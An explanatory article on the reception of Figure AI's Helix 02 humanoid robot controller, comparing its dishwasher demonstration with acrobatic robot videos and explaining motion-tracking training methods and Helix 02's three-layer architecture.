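# The reception of Figure AI's Helix 02 and the comparison with acrobatic humanoid robots

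## Humanoid demonstrations and their critics before January 2026

On 27 January 2026 the Californian company Figure AI released Helix 02, a control system for humanoid robots, with a four-minute video of a robot emptying and refilling a dishwasher. Journalists, commentators and Figure itself contrasted the video with rival makers' demonstrations of backflips, dances and staged fights. People have argued since about which kind of demonstration is better evidence of a useful robot, and whether Figure's robot would work in a messier kitchen.

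A humanoid robot here means a machine of roughly human form, with two legs, two arms and a torso. The case for this shape is economic. Homes and factories already suit human bodies, so a machine with the same body plan could in principle do existing jobs without anyone rebuilding the workplace. Brett Adcock, Figure's chief executive, presents the alternative as millions of different robots with one task each. Rodney Brooks quoted that line in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* in September 2025 and called the hope that humanoids could stand in for human workers within decades "pure fantasy thinking". Brooks's group at MIT started building humanoids in 1992, and his present company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has both expertise and a commercial interest in the question.

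Waseda University in Tokyo built a humanoid robot in the early 1970s, but the present scale of investment is new. Figure had raised billions from backers including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, according to Quartz's *China’s robot Olympics just ended*. The article lists 1X Technologies among the American firms making much the same promise. Tesla is developing a humanoid called Optimus, and Boston Dynamics, which began as an offshoot of MIT, has shown versions of its Atlas since 2013. The most relevant Chinese makers here are Unitree, of Hangzhou, and EngineAI, which started in Shenzhen in 2023. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* reported in late 2025 that Figure's robots worked on assembly lines, while Unitree's were still used mostly for research and demonstrations. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots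 are still years from ‘ChatGPT moment’*, reported that Unitree's shares nonetheless rose 460% when it went public in August 2026, the same week that its founder, Wang Xingxing, said the industry's breakthrough might still be far away.

Companies demonstrate robots to persuade investors and customers. The Chinese firms that took dancing and fighting robots to Las Vegas in January 2026 were hoping for foreign orders, according to Yicai Global's *China's Embodied-AI Firms Exhibit Dancing, Fighting Robots at CES*. Viewers of a video may be unable to tell whether the robots are autonomous, or even whether they are all real. Some robots are teleoperated, which means a person controls them from a distance through a suit, a headset or handheld controllers. In November 2025, more than two months before Helix 02 came out, Figure's chief executive, Adcock, publicly accused the Chinese firm UBTECH of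 faking most of the robots in a video that showed hundreds of its Walker S2 machines marching into shipping containers. He said that only the robot in front was real and cited the reflections on the machines' heads as evidence, according to Shenzhen Government Online.

### Flips, kicks and a boxing ring

On 19 March 2025, Boston Dynamics released a one-minute video of Atlas walking, running, crawling, turning a cartwheel and break dancing. The company's page for the video, *Walk, Run, Crawl, RL Fun*, attributes the movements to reinforcement learning, with recorded human movement and animation as the reference. In this method, called motion tracking, a policy learns in simulation to reproduce a recorded movement without falling over. Popular Science's *Humanoid robots are breakdancing, with mixed results* found the crawl stiff and thought the sweeping leg moves could use some work. New Atlas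 reported that Unitree's G1 was doing side flips by the same month.

On 2 December 2025, EngineAI announced the T800, a robot 1.73 metres tall and weighing 75 kilograms, with a video of kung fu and high kicks so smooth that viewers took it for computer graphics. The company released behind-the-scenes footage, then on 6 December posted a clip of the robot kicking the company's chief executive, Zhao Tongyang, who wore thick padding. The first kick missed because Zhao backed away, and a later one knocked him to the floor. Frank Landymore of Futurism enjoyed the clip and remarked that rival companies had already overused shadowboxing demonstrations. New Atlas' *T800 humanoid kung fu kicks its way to mass production* noted that EngineAI had yet to show the robot folding a towel or threading a needle, though its first jobs were to be on production lines, where fine handling may matter less. The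 clip is decent evidence that the T800 exists and kicks hard, but it does not show whether a person was choosing the kicks.

Later that month, six G1 robots in silver sequins danced behind the pop star Wang Leehom at a concert in Chengdu and finished with simultaneous Webster flips, which are forward somersaults off one foot. Elon Musk reposted the video with the word "Impressive", according to TechNode's *Elon Musk shares video of Unitree G1 humanoid robots pulling off backflips* (2025). Unitree said its engineers had rehearsed repeatedly with the production crew, eHangzhou's *Elon Musk calls Chinese humanoid robots concert performance 'impressive'* (2025) reported. Such rehearsal is normal for a concert, and it means the routine and the stage were both known in advance.

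The biggest gathering was at the Consumer Electronics Show (CES), the trade fair held in Las Vegas every January. Humanoids danced, somersaulted, dealt blackjack and played table tennis. Unitree had two G1s fight in a ring wearing protective headgear, and one was nearly knocked out of the booth. BGR's *4 Cool Robots You Might Have Missed From CES 2026* (2026) called the bout "more clunky than impressive" but acknowledged that it showed how stable the robots had become.

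### "Cool, now wash the dishes"

By then the objection to such demonstrations was common. In *The Robot Olympics Are Here*, published on 29 December, four weeks before Figure's video, Harvey (2025) wrote that the comments under robot videos follow a script. When a robot does something flashy, everyone replies "cool, now wash the dishes", and when one tries to wash the dishes, they reply "not like that".

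People in the industry made the same complaint at a conference that Fortune held in San Francisco on 9 December, as Gordon (2025) reported in *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard*. Stephanie Zhan, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, said viewers cannot tell from viral videos how a company trained its robot or whether the robot can work in an uncontrolled place. To explain the technical reason, Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics startup Skild AI, played a clip of one of his company's robots skipping down a sidewalk and observed that "apart from the ground, the robot is not interacting with anything". Someone picking up a bottle or climbing stairs, he said, continuously uses vision to correct the movement, far more than a routine on a flat floor requires.

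In late 2025, Scientific American gave the gap between simulation and the real world as the reason "a robot parkour star can't wash your dishes". Robots can train thousands of times faster in simulation, but friction, soft materials and odd lighting are hard to simulate, so a task that works there can fail in a real room.

*Dancing isn't enough* (Chapman, 2026), an Agence France-Presse report from CES dated 8 January, described impatience among some in the industry. Christian Rokseth, founder of the trade guide Humanoid Guide, said companies had shown dancing and kung fu and should "now show us that they can be productive". Henny Admoni, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, said of the many new firms claiming autonomy that "these systems tend to be teleoperated". Criticism also came from Boston Dynamics, the company most famous for acrobatic robots. Robert Playter, then its chief executive,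 told a panel that his firm had been doing "YouTube-video parkour" ten years earlier and that "the hard stuff is useful work", as Scientific American's *At CES 2026, AI Leaves the Screen and Enters the Real World* (2026) reported.

Several of these critics had a commercial interest in the question. Pathak sells software for general-purpose robots, and Playter's company was preparing Atlas for trials in Hyundai's factories, so both gain if buyers stop being impressed by flips. Admoni's warning, however, applies equally to a video of chores.

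### Moravec's paradox

Zhan summed up her point as "what looks hard is easy, but what looks easy is really hard". She was paraphrasing Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher who wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was difficult or impossible. Erdil (2024) notes in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that machines could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, which people find hard to do in their heads. It took until the 2010s for machines to match people at drawing a box around each cat in a photograph, a task people find easy.

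Moravec argued that sensing and moving feel effortless because evolution has refined them for something like a billion years, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels like work. People also can't put into words how they scrub a pan, and nobody posts instructions for it, so the text used to train language models contains very little of the skill.

Moravec's paradox fits backflips less well than conference speakers suggest. Moravec contrasted reasoning with perception and movement, and a backflip is movement. His evolutionary explanation therefore implies that backflips, like walking, should be hard for machines. Pathak pointed to the difference between a flip and washing dishes. A flip involves only one body and the floor and can go the same way every time, while washing dishes involves wet, breakable objects whose positions vary. People rank the flip higher because few of them can do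 one.

In January 2026 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objected in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody had ever tested the paradox. A test would take a broad sample of tasks and plot their difficulty for people against their difficulty for machines. Many tasks are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices, but researchers find neither kind interesting. If these are left out, the remaining tasks will appear to show an inverse relation whether or not one exists across all tasks. Narayanan also thinks the paradox gives false comfort about robotics. Computer vision was a favourite example of a problem that was easy for people and hard for machines until deep learning made it tractable around 2012.

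### Holson's household Olympics

Household chores had provided a new example of such a surprise a few weeks before Narayanan wrote. In August 2025 Beijing hosted the first World Humanoid Robot Games, with about 500 robots in 25 events. Benjie Holson, a roboticist at Robust AI, was "kinda disappointed". As far as he could tell, every kickboxer was the same Unitree model running the same code. In September his *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* proposed fifteen household tasks instead. He demonstrated them himself in a silver bodysuit and promised real medals. The robot had to be general-purpose and work autonomously, but it could have wheels. Each entry had to be an uncut video at normal speed, and the robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson had.

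Holson chose chores that seemed to need abilities robots lacked with the best method at the time, learning from demonstration. In this method, a person teleoperates a robot through a short activity hundreds of times, and a neural network learns to imitate the recordings. According to Holson, the robots got no force feedback at the wrist, had no sense of touch, could do little with their fingers beyond opening and closing them, and were precise only to perhaps one to three centimetres. Folding a towel needs none of these missing abilities, which is why there were so many towel-folding videos.

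On 22 December 2025 the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence, in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), published its attempt at the list.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold | What Physical Intelligence completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with round knob | Self-closing push door with lever handle | Self-closing pull door with lever handle | Gold |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt | Turn a sock inside-out | Hang a dress shirt that has one sleeve inside-out, and do up a button | Bronze and silver |
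| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels | Make a peanut butter sandwich | Turn a key in a lock, starting with the keyring in the hand | All three, but the robot picked the key up from a table |
| Fingertips | Roll matched socks | Use a dog-waste bag | Peel an orange without tools | Silver; the orange only with a tool |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter with a wet sponge | Clean peanut butter off its own hand | Wash a greasy pan | All three |

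The company won gold in three events and silver in the other two. The dress shirt task was physically impossible because the gripper was too wide for the sleeve. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, an interview with Holson in the July 2026 issue, credits the company with eleven of the fifteen tasks. The company itself counted ten, excluding the orange task because the tool broke the rules.

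Physical Intelligence started with π0.6, a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements and had already been trained on a wide range of robot tasks. The company then trained it further on each chore. Most chores took under nine hours of new data, and the sock took about eight. So little data was enough only because of the earlier training. When the company gave the same extra training to an ordinary vision-and-language model with no robot experience, that model completed none of the tasks and got on average 9% of the way through them. The full system got 72% of the way and succeeded 52% of the time, which is a remarkable research result but too unreliable for a household appliance.

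The hardware surprised Holson most. The robots had pincer grippers and no force sensors. A camera near the fingers recorded how the rubber, the knife and the bread bent, and the model inferred the forces from the images. Holson had picked peanut butter because he thought spreading it required force feedback, and keys because he thought they required many-fingered hands. "I was wrong on all those counts," he wrote, in a passage reprinted by the newsletter *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*. He had expected the hardest tasks to remain unsolved for a year or more. He told Scientific American that he used to think home robots were at least fifteen years away and now says at least six.

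Concerns about reliability and safety kept Holson from going lower. He said the same system might not work with a different table, lighting and sock, and that each step towards generality seems to take about ten times more data. Brooks, who works closely with Holson and had endorsed the fifteen tasks, made a related point about Figure in September 2025. The company had just announced a plan to train its robots on video of people doing everyday tasks, and had faulted older methods for missing the messiness of the real world. Brooks found the sample videos "distinctly unmessy, and uncrowded, unlike any real home".

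## How robots were taught to dance, flip and fight

Many of the dances, flips and kicks in these demonstrations came from motion tracking, the method behind Atlas's cartwheel. It produces a policy, a learned function that turns what a robot senses into its next movement command. Unitree used LAFAN1, a public collection of motion-capture recordings, to teach its H1 and G1 robots to dance, according to Robotics 24/7's *Unitree Robotics teaches humanoids to dance with motion capture data*. Research groups have published details of the method, mostly for the G1, the same model that danced in Chengdu and boxed in Las Vegas.

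### From a person's movement to the robot's joints

The process starts with recording a person's movements. Experiential Technologies' *G1 Moves* (2026) is an open collection of 60 motion clips for the G1, including dance and karate. A system combining cameras with laser distance sensing recorded most of the performers at 60 frames a second, without suits or markers. Ordinary phone video also works, but gives less precise results to clean up afterwards.

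A robot can't use the recording directly because its proportions differ from a person's and it has fewer joints. The recording system represents the performer as a skeleton with 51 joints, while the G1 has 29 motors. For each frame, software searches for the joint angles within the robot's limits that best match the person's pose. It then lowers the whole figure until the feet touch the ground. For clips made from video, it also corrects frames in which an arm would pass through the body.

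The result, called the reference motion, is a table with one row per frame, giving the position and orientation of the robot's pelvis and the angle of every joint. It does not include forces or surrounding objects such as furniture. A robot that copied a recording of someone sitting down would fall over backwards, because the recording leaves out the chair. *SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a much larger project at the chip maker NVIDIA, therefore had to discard recordings of people sitting or climbing stairs, since the robot could not physically carry them out.

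### Practice in simulation

The next step, which takes most of the work, is reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. G1 Moves runs 8,192 simulated robots at once on a single graphics processor (GPU). The policy gives each robot a target angle for every joint 50 times a second. A simple controller at the joint then applies a torque that grows with the distance between the target and the actual angle, as a spring would. The training algorithm makes the policy more likely to repeat commands that led to higher rewards.

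At first the simulated robots fall almost immediately. They can balance after about 1,000 rounds of training, and their accuracy levels off after 5,000 to 10,000. The remaining rounds mostly remove jitter and improve the fast parts.

The reward usually has this form:

reward = w₁ · exp(−e₁²/σ₁²) + w₂ · exp(−e₂²/σ₂²) + … − penalties

Each *e* is an error, such as the distance between the robot's limbs and their positions in the reference. The weight *w* sets how much that error matters, and σ sets how large it can get before the reward drops sharply. G1 Moves and SONIC both have separate terms for the position, orientation and speed of body parts, and penalise jerky commands and joints that go past their limits.

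Both projects set *w* to 1 and σ to 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) for the orientation of body parts. If small errors in the joints leave every tracked body part 0.1 radians (6 degrees) away from the reference, the term is exp(−0.01/0.16), or about 0.94 out of a possible 1. If every part is off by 0.8 radians (46 degrees), the term is exp(−0.64/0.16), or about 0.02.

Small errors therefore reduce the reward only slightly, so the policy can shift an arm or a hip to keep its balance. Large errors lose nearly all the reward. A robot that has already fallen gets almost no reward whatever it does, so the algorithm can learn little from the rest of the attempt. G1 Moves deals with this by ending an attempt once the torso is more than 0.8 radians from the reference.

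### What the policy senses

At each step the G1 Moves policy receives 160 numbers. Of these, 67 give the reference angle and speed of each joint and how far the torso is from where it should be. Another 64 are proprioception, the robot's sensing of its own joint angles and speeds and of how fast its body is moving and turning. The other 29 are the policy's previous command.

None of the 160 numbers comes from a camera, and none represents an object, a wall or a goal. SONIC's tracker has the same kinds of input, plus data from the previous ten steps. It can throw punches when a user asks for boxing, but its inputs include no information about an opponent. NVIDIA's training recordings include thousands of clips of people handling props and tools, but the reward measures only the movement, so a policy can earn the maximum reward for a sweeping motion without a broom.

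### Making the policy work on a real robot

No simulator matches a real robot exactly, so a policy trained with one fixed set of physics may depend on details that are wrong. Researchers therefore vary the physics during training. For SONIC, Luo and colleagues varied the friction coefficient of surfaces from 0.3 to 1.6, shifted the robot's centre of mass by up to 10 centimetres, and gave it random shoves that changed its speed by up to half a metre per second.

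Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondMimic*, varied friction, the centre of mass and joint calibration. They varied the delay between sensing and acting only for a second, slower kind of policy, for which the delay was long enough to matter. They think too much variation makes movement worse, and they credit part of their success to limiting it.

The finished policy then runs on the robot's own computer without further training, which researchers call zero-shot transfer. BeyondMimic's tracking policies take less than a millisecond per step on the G1's processor.

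### From animated characters to the G1

The method comes from computer animation. In *DeepMimic*, Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) trained simulated characters to copy recordings lasting half a second to five seconds, including a backflip, a cartwheel and a spinning kick. Each skill needed its own policy and often several days of training. The policies were also specific to one body. When the team put the humanoid character's backflip policy into a simulated Atlas, it scored 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.63 for a policy trained for Atlas from the same recording.

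To teach the backflip, Peng and colleagues started attempts at random points in the recording, including in mid-air, so that the policy could learn to land before it learned to take off. When every attempt started with the character standing, policies never learned the flip and made a small backward hop instead, because a character that can't yet land loses reward by jumping.

BeyondMimic, from the University of California, Berkeley, and Stanford University, applied this approach to a real G1, using much longer recordings. The LAFAN1 recordings last about three minutes each and mix easy stretches with very hard ones. Liao and colleagues had the simulated robot start practice more often at the points where it had been failing. With this change, the policy completed one whole dance recording after 8,000 rounds of training, whereas without it the policy still failed at the cartwheel after 30,000.

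The team trained on 25 of the references, and the simulated robot completed all of them. They tested the real robot on 29 difficult clips rather than the full recordings, because their test area was too small. The G1 did two cartwheels in a row and jumped through a 360-degree turn. It also repeated shorter moves, such as a side kick, five times in a row. It occasionally failed, particularly when getting up from the floor, because its estimate of its own position drifted. The results are strong evidence that tracking works on hardware, though the team chose the clips and gave no overall failure rate.

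A BeyondMimic tracking policy follows the recording it was trained on. With SONIC, NVIDIA aimed for a single policy that could follow almost any movement, including new ones. It started with about 700 hours of motion capture and kept 611, or more than 100 million frames. Training took seven days on 128 GPUs.

In simulation, SONIC's largest network completed 99.6% of clips of movement types absent from its training. A network with about a thirty-fifth as many parameters completed 98.0%, so the extra size raised the completion rate by only 1.6 percentage points. On a real G1, the policy completed 123 of 124 movements, with one attempt at each. The robot's feet were on average 5.4 centimetres from their reference positions, compared with 2.9 in simulation.

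### How cheap it has become

By 2026, training a tracker no longer required a company's budget. In *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?*, Amadio and Mingo Hoffman (2026) trained general policies on 11,151 movements, each in about 25 hours on one consumer graphics card. Every version they tested completed 1,024 new movements in simulation without a fall, and the policies also worked on a real G1.

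G1 Moves shows what a beginner can do. Its creator, Mitch Chaiet, runs an entertainment robotics studio in Austin, Texas. He started learning robotics in September 2025 with no experience, according to *Teaching a Robot to Dance*, an article by Dell, whose workstations he uses and promotes. By March 2026 his project had published 60 clips, about 30 minutes of movement, with a trained policy for each. Each policy took between 1.5 and 5 hours to train on a single workstation GPU. The whole set took about 180 GPU-hours, an average of three hours per clip, whereas DeepMimic had often needed days for a clip of a few seconds.

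Part of the saving comes from faster simulators and part from reusing others' published work. The six tracking terms in the G1 Moves reward have the same weights and σ values as six of the seven in SONIC, and NVIDIA had adapted SONIC's training settings from BeyondMimic. Newcomers therefore don't have to work out for themselves the settings for teaching a robot to cartwheel. These costs exclude the robot itself.

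The results are also less reliable on hardware than in simulation. Experiential Technologies reports a trained policy for every clip, but warns that nobody has validated them for safe real-world use. Chaiet told Dell that "even a slightly slanted driveway causes the robot to fall over".

### Why a dancer can survive a push and ignore a chair

In *Introducing Helix 02*, Figure described most earlier humanoid demonstrations as systems that "replay motions planned offline with limited feedback" and said that the behaviour collapses if an object shifts. This description treats three kinds of control as one, although they fail in different ways.

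| Control | What the robot corrects for | If someone pushes it | If someone puts a chair in its path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed playback | Only the angle of each joint | It probably falls | It walks into the chair |
| Motion tracking | Its own tilt, speed and posture, typically 50 times a second | It usually recovers from a moderate push | It walks into the chair, then may or may not stay up |
| Control that responds to objects | Its own body and whatever its sensors detect around it | It can recover if it also has a good balance controller | It can go round the chair, if its training or programming covers this |

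A dance produced by motion tracking follows a fixed plan, but the motor commands differ every time. A push tilts the torso and throws off the joints' speeds, which immediately changes the policy's inputs. The policy was trained on thousands of similar disturbances, and responses that brought the robot back to the reference earned more reward. Even without pushes in training, DeepMimic's policy for a spinning kick withstood simulated shoves, forwards or sideways, that lasted a fifth of a second with a force of 600 newtons, roughly the weight of a 60-kilogram person.

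Moving a chair into the robot's path changes none of those inputs until the robot touches it. The reference still runs through that spot, and training rewarded the policy for following the reference. Hitting the chair would affect the inputs much as a push would, and the policy would then try to return to the same path.

Many trackers also don't follow an exact path across the floor. In SONIC's test, a movement succeeded if the heights of the pelvis, hands and feet stayed within 25 centimetres of the reference, so a robot could drift sideways and still pass. In Amadio and Mingo Hoffman's simulations, the robot was about 20 centimetres out of position on average under the standard policy. An error that size doesn't matter when a robot dances on an empty stage, but it would make a robot miss a cup it was reaching for.

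Peng and colleagues tested whether a simulated character could use a copied movement to achieve a goal. When its policy was rewarded only for imitation, the character hit a randomly placed target with a spinning kick 19% of the time. Adding a reward for hitting the target raised this to 99%. For throwing a ball at a target, the same change raised success from 5% to 75%. However, the simulator supplied the target's exact coordinates, which a real robot has to find for itself.

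Researchers have added information about the surroundings in several ways. BeyondMimic's second kind of policy could steer a real G1 around obstacles, but an external motion-capture system located them. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote in *PGMT* that the success of trackers "remains largely confined to flat ground". They gave the policy a map of ground heights covering a square two metres across, which let their G1 depart from the reference to climb stairs and cross obstacles up to 37 centimetres high. *Perceptive Behavior Foundation Model* (2026) uses a similar map and no camera image. Heights are enough for placing feet but not for distinguishing a chair from a crate, and the policy still needs a reference to determine where it goes.

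That reference can also be live. SONIC's tracker can follow a person wearing a virtual-reality headset, and the robot can then avoid a chair because the person has seen it. A video of a robot reacting sensibly to objects may therefore show a good tracker and a human operator, so Admoni's warning about teleoperation matters as much for chores as for dancing.

NVIDIA also replaced the operator with a model that uses camera images and instructions to choose movements for the tracker to carry out. Luo and colleagues trained it on 200 to 3,900 teleoperated examples per task. The G1 walked to a table and put an apple on a plate in 18 of 20 attempts. In 6 of 10 attempts, it picked up a drinks can, opened a bin by its foot pedal and threw the can in. The average success rate over five tasks was 75%, compared with 99% for the recorded movements on the same robot. There were few attempts at each task,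 but the gap suggests that choosing the right movement for an object was harder than carrying it out.

Figure is therefore right to call a recorded dance a "replay" in the sense that the robot doesn't choose the movements, but the word understates the role of feedback in keeping the robot upright. Helix 02 relies on that feedback too. Its lowest layer learned to balance by tracking more than 1,000 hours of human movement in simulation.

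## What Figure released on 27 January 2026

Figure announced Helix 02 with a technical post and a set of videos. The main video shows a robot working for four minutes in a full-sized kitchen. Figure says the robot used only its onboard sensors, with no resets or human help.

The robot walks to the dishwasher, takes out the clean dishes and carries them across the room. Tangermann's *New Helix Video Shows Robot Loading and Unloading Dishwasher Pretty Damn Well* describes how it puts them in upper cabinets and drawers and then loads dirty dishes. Finally, it starts the dishwasher. When its hands are full, it closes a drawer with its hip and lifts the open dishwasher door with its foot. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that the dishes are plastic.

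Figure counts 61 actions in the video, or about one every four seconds. It doesn't define an action, so someone else might get a very different count. The length of the sequence matters because each action adds a chance of failure. A robot that got each action right 99% of the time, and could never correct an error, would complete all 61 in about 54% of attempts. Robots can sometimes try again after a missed grasp, and Figure lists error recovery among the abilities shown. The company believes that no humanoid had completed a longer or more complex task autonomously, which is hard to check because roboticists have no agreed measure of complexity.

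Reporters used different names for the robot. Tangermann called it Figure 02, while Ngo (2026), in *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*, called it Helix 02, which is the name of the software. The Decoder identified the hardware as Figure 03, the company's third model. The Decoder is very probably right, because Helix 02 takes input from palm cameras and fingertip sensors that Figure introduced with that model.

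### Four tasks for the hands

Figure also released four shorter videos of the robot using its fingers, and says that these too were autonomous. In one, the robot holds a bottle and unscrews the cap, which requires a grip firm enough to turn the cap without crushing the bottle. In another, it picks a single pill out of a medicine organiser, often while its own hand blocks the view from its head. In the third, it pushes a syringe plunger to dispense exactly 5 millilitres, although the resistance varies. In the last, it picks small metal parts from BotQ, Figure's own factory, out of a box where they overlap and shift as it touches them.

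The robot has a camera in each palm for objects that the head camera can't see. Its fingertip sensors respond to forces as small as three grams, about the weight of a paperclip according to Figure. When Holson drew up his household Olympics, he included touch and skilled fingers among the abilities he said robots lacked, so these videos in some ways address his criticism more directly than the dishwasher demonstration does.

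Figure says such tasks were "previously out of reach" and credits the new sensors. However, Physical Intelligence had recently managed tasks involving keys and peanut butter without any force sensors. Figure didn't show its robot attempting the four tasks with the touch sensors or palm cameras switched off, so viewers can't judge how much either contributed.

### From an instruction to the motors

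Helix 02 has three layers, which run at different speeds.

| Layer | What it receives | What it produces | Updates per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 2 | The scene and instructions in ordinary language | Goals for System 1, in order | Not stated; 7 to 9 in the first Helix |
| System 1 | System 2's goals, head and palm cameras, fingertip touch, full-body proprioception | A target for every joint, including the fingers | 200 |
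| System 0 | System 1's targets, the state of the joints, the motion of the robot's base | Commands to the actuators that drive the joints | 1,000 |

Figure gives "Carry the bowls to the counter" as one example of a goal. It hasn't published a recording of the signals inside the robot, but its description of the layers is detailed enough to trace this instruction through them.

System 2 has to identify the bowls and the counter. It then produces a latent, a list of numbers whose meaning the networks learned during training. The latent represents the goal but contains no route or footsteps. Figure says System 2 doesn't need to plan steps or work out how the arms and legs should cooperate.

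System 1 uses the latent, the camera images, the touch readings and the robot's joint positions to calculate where every joint should be next. As the fingers close around a bowl, the palm camera can show the part that the hand hides from the head camera, and the fingertip sensors register the contact. When the robot walks, the same network has to move the legs while keeping the fingers closed. If someone put a chair in the way, System 1 would have to change the joint targets.

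System 0 turns those targets into actuator commands while keeping the robot upright. It receives no images, so it cannot identify bowls or chairs. When the robot lifts the bowls, their weight shifts its balance, and System 0 can respond only to the resulting changes in its joints and body motion.

System 1 produces new targets every 5 milliseconds, and System 0 issues new commands every millisecond. Over an average action, which lasts four seconds, that makes about 800 sets of targets and 4,000 sets of commands. If System 2 still runs at the speed of the first Helix, it updates the goal only about 30 times in those four seconds.

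*OpenHLM* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites Helix 02 as an example of a design in which a vision-and-language model sends whole-body commands to a faster tracking controller. In such systems the model typically runs 10 times a second and the controller 50 times. The corresponding layers of Helix 02 run twenty times as fast, at 200 and 1,000 times a second.

Figure doesn't give the frame rate of the cameras. If they take 30 or 60 pictures a second, as ordinary cameras do, most of System 1's updates reuse an old picture and only the touch and joint readings are new. So the faster updates don't necessarily make the robot react twenty times as fast to what it sees.

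### Why the foot matters

Tangermann interpreted the hip and foot movements as human-like flourishes from the motion-capture data. The movements also show that the robot can use its legs for something other than walking, which many humanoids can't do.

Engineers have usually given a robot's arms and legs separate controllers. Figure describes the result as a cycle in which the robot walks, stops, steadies itself, reaches, grasps and walks again. Separate control is difficult because the arms and legs constantly affect each other. Lifting something changes the robot's balance, and taking a step changes what it can reach.

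Hu and colleagues compared separate control of the upper and lower body with whole-body control on Unitree's G1. For each task, they collected 40 demonstrations with separate control and another 40 with an operator in a motion-capture rig controlling every joint, then trained a model on each set. One task was to open a bin by pressing its foot pedal and throw a bottle away. The robot with separate control couldn't do this at all, because its leg controller accepted only a walking speed and a body height, not a command to press a pedal. The whole-body version completed 85% of the task on average. When the robots had to walk to a can of cola and move it, the version with separate control took about 42 steps and the whole-body version took 12.

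Separate control did better than whole-body control on a task that involved moving a cup from a shelf, averaging 93% progress compared with 80%, although with five attempts each the difference could easily be chance. Figure's case for whole-body control is therefore strongest for tasks like lifting a dishwasher door with a foot, which a robot with a standard walking controller could not attempt.

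*Physical AI* (2026) explains that giving every joint a target restricts movement more than setting targets for only a few parts of the body, which leaves the rest free to adapt to supports and contacts. System 1 therefore has to produce a sensible position for the whole robot. In a simpler design, it would supply only a hand position, and the lower layer would find a suitable stance.

### System 0 and the dancing robots

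Figure trained System 0 on its 1,000 hours of human movement data, using more than 200,000 parallel simulations with varied physics. The network has 10 million parameters, which is tiny compared with language models.

This is motion tracking, the family of methods behind the acrobatic demonstrations. Figure chose it for much the same reason NVIDIA chose it for SONIC. Copying human movement covers walking, turning, crouching and reaching with one objective, so engineers do not have to design a separate reward for each.

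System 0 had more training data than SONIC, but its network is an ordinary size, since Luo and colleagues trained SONIC networks of 1.2 million to 42 million parameters. The SONIC tracker used to put the apple on the plate can also make a robot dance to music, so the same network can be the bottom layer for both dancing and chores.

Helix 02 differs from a recorded dance in that System 1 computes the targets from camera and touch data while the robot moves. NVIDIA's design is similar, but its vision model sent the tracker a compressed code of 64 numbers for the body's movement, plus 14 joint angles for the hands.

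Figure says that System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++ code. The line count roughly indicates how much engineering went into the old controller, but it is not evidence that the robot balances better with System 0. Figure gave no tracking errors or completion rates for System 0, both of which Luo and colleagues published for SONIC.

The company also calls Helix 02 "a single neural system", which is only loosely accurate. System 1 is one network that connects all the sensors to all the joints, a real change from separate controllers for arms and legs. But System 0 is another network, trained separately in simulation, and System 2 sits above both.

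Despite this shared method, Figure used the announcement to criticise acrobatic robots. It described jumping, dancing and yoga as "impressive short-horizon behaviors" but said nearly all of them had the same limitation, that "they are not truly steerable".

Figure's point about steering was already a little out of date. SONIC, which NVIDIA had described two months earlier, let a user change the robot's speed, direction and style of walking while it moved, or type an instruction such as "dance like a monkey". Its planner could revise the movement every tenth of a second. In these demonstrations, though, a person steered the robot. If Figure meant that the robot should change course on its own when, for example, a cup has moved, its criticism does apply to most dances.

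### What had changed since the first Helix

Figure's *Helix*, published in February 2025, introduced Systems 1 and 2. The networks controlled only the upper body (the torso, head, wrists and fingers), with 35 independent movements. New Atlas' *Figure's humanoids start doing tasks they weren't trained for* reported on the main demonstration, in which two Figure 02 robots put away groceries they had never handled, passing some to each other. When someone asked for "the desert item", a robot picked a toy cactus out of a pile.

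Figure disclosed much more about training on that occasion. System 2 was an open-source vision-and-language model with 7 billion parameters, and System 1 was a network with 80 million. Both learned from about 500 hours of recordings of people teleoperating robots. To label the recordings with instructions, Figure showed another model clips from the robots' cameras and asked it what instruction would have led to the action. Figure then trained the two systems together until their output was close to what the operators had done.

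In early September 2025, Figure's *Helix Loads the Dishwasher* presented a robot that separated stacked plates, turned a glass over from one hand to the other and placed the dishes in the rack, where they had to fit to within about a centimetre. Dorn's *Humanoid Robot Autonomously Loads Dishes Into a Dishwasher Without Breaking Anything* reproduced the company's announcement, which identified the robot as Figure 02. Figure said it had used the same model that folded towels and sorted packages, with "no new algorithms" and only new data, but didn't say how much data.

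| | February 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Figure 02 | Figure 02 | Figure 03 |
| What Helix controlled | Upper body | Upper body | Whole body |
| Kitchen task | Putting away groceries | Loading a dishwasher | Unloading, putting away, reloading and starting the machine |
| Touch sensors and palm cameras in use | No | No | Yes |
| Training data Figure described | About 500 hours of teleoperation | "New data", no amount | Over 1,000 hours of human movement for System 0; nothing for System 1 |

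Figure's robots could already place dishes in a rack before January 2026. In the January release, the robot also walked around with the dishes, used its whole body, and combined many such actions into one task.

### What Figure left out

The most important gap is in the last cell of the table, because Figure did not say how it trained System 1 for the kitchen. Tangermann credited the robot's "dishwasher mastery" to the 1,000 hours of human movement and the practice in simulation. The human movement data taught System 0 to balance and follow targets, but System 0 receives no images, so it can't have learned from that data what a dishwasher is. That knowledge has to be in the upper layers.

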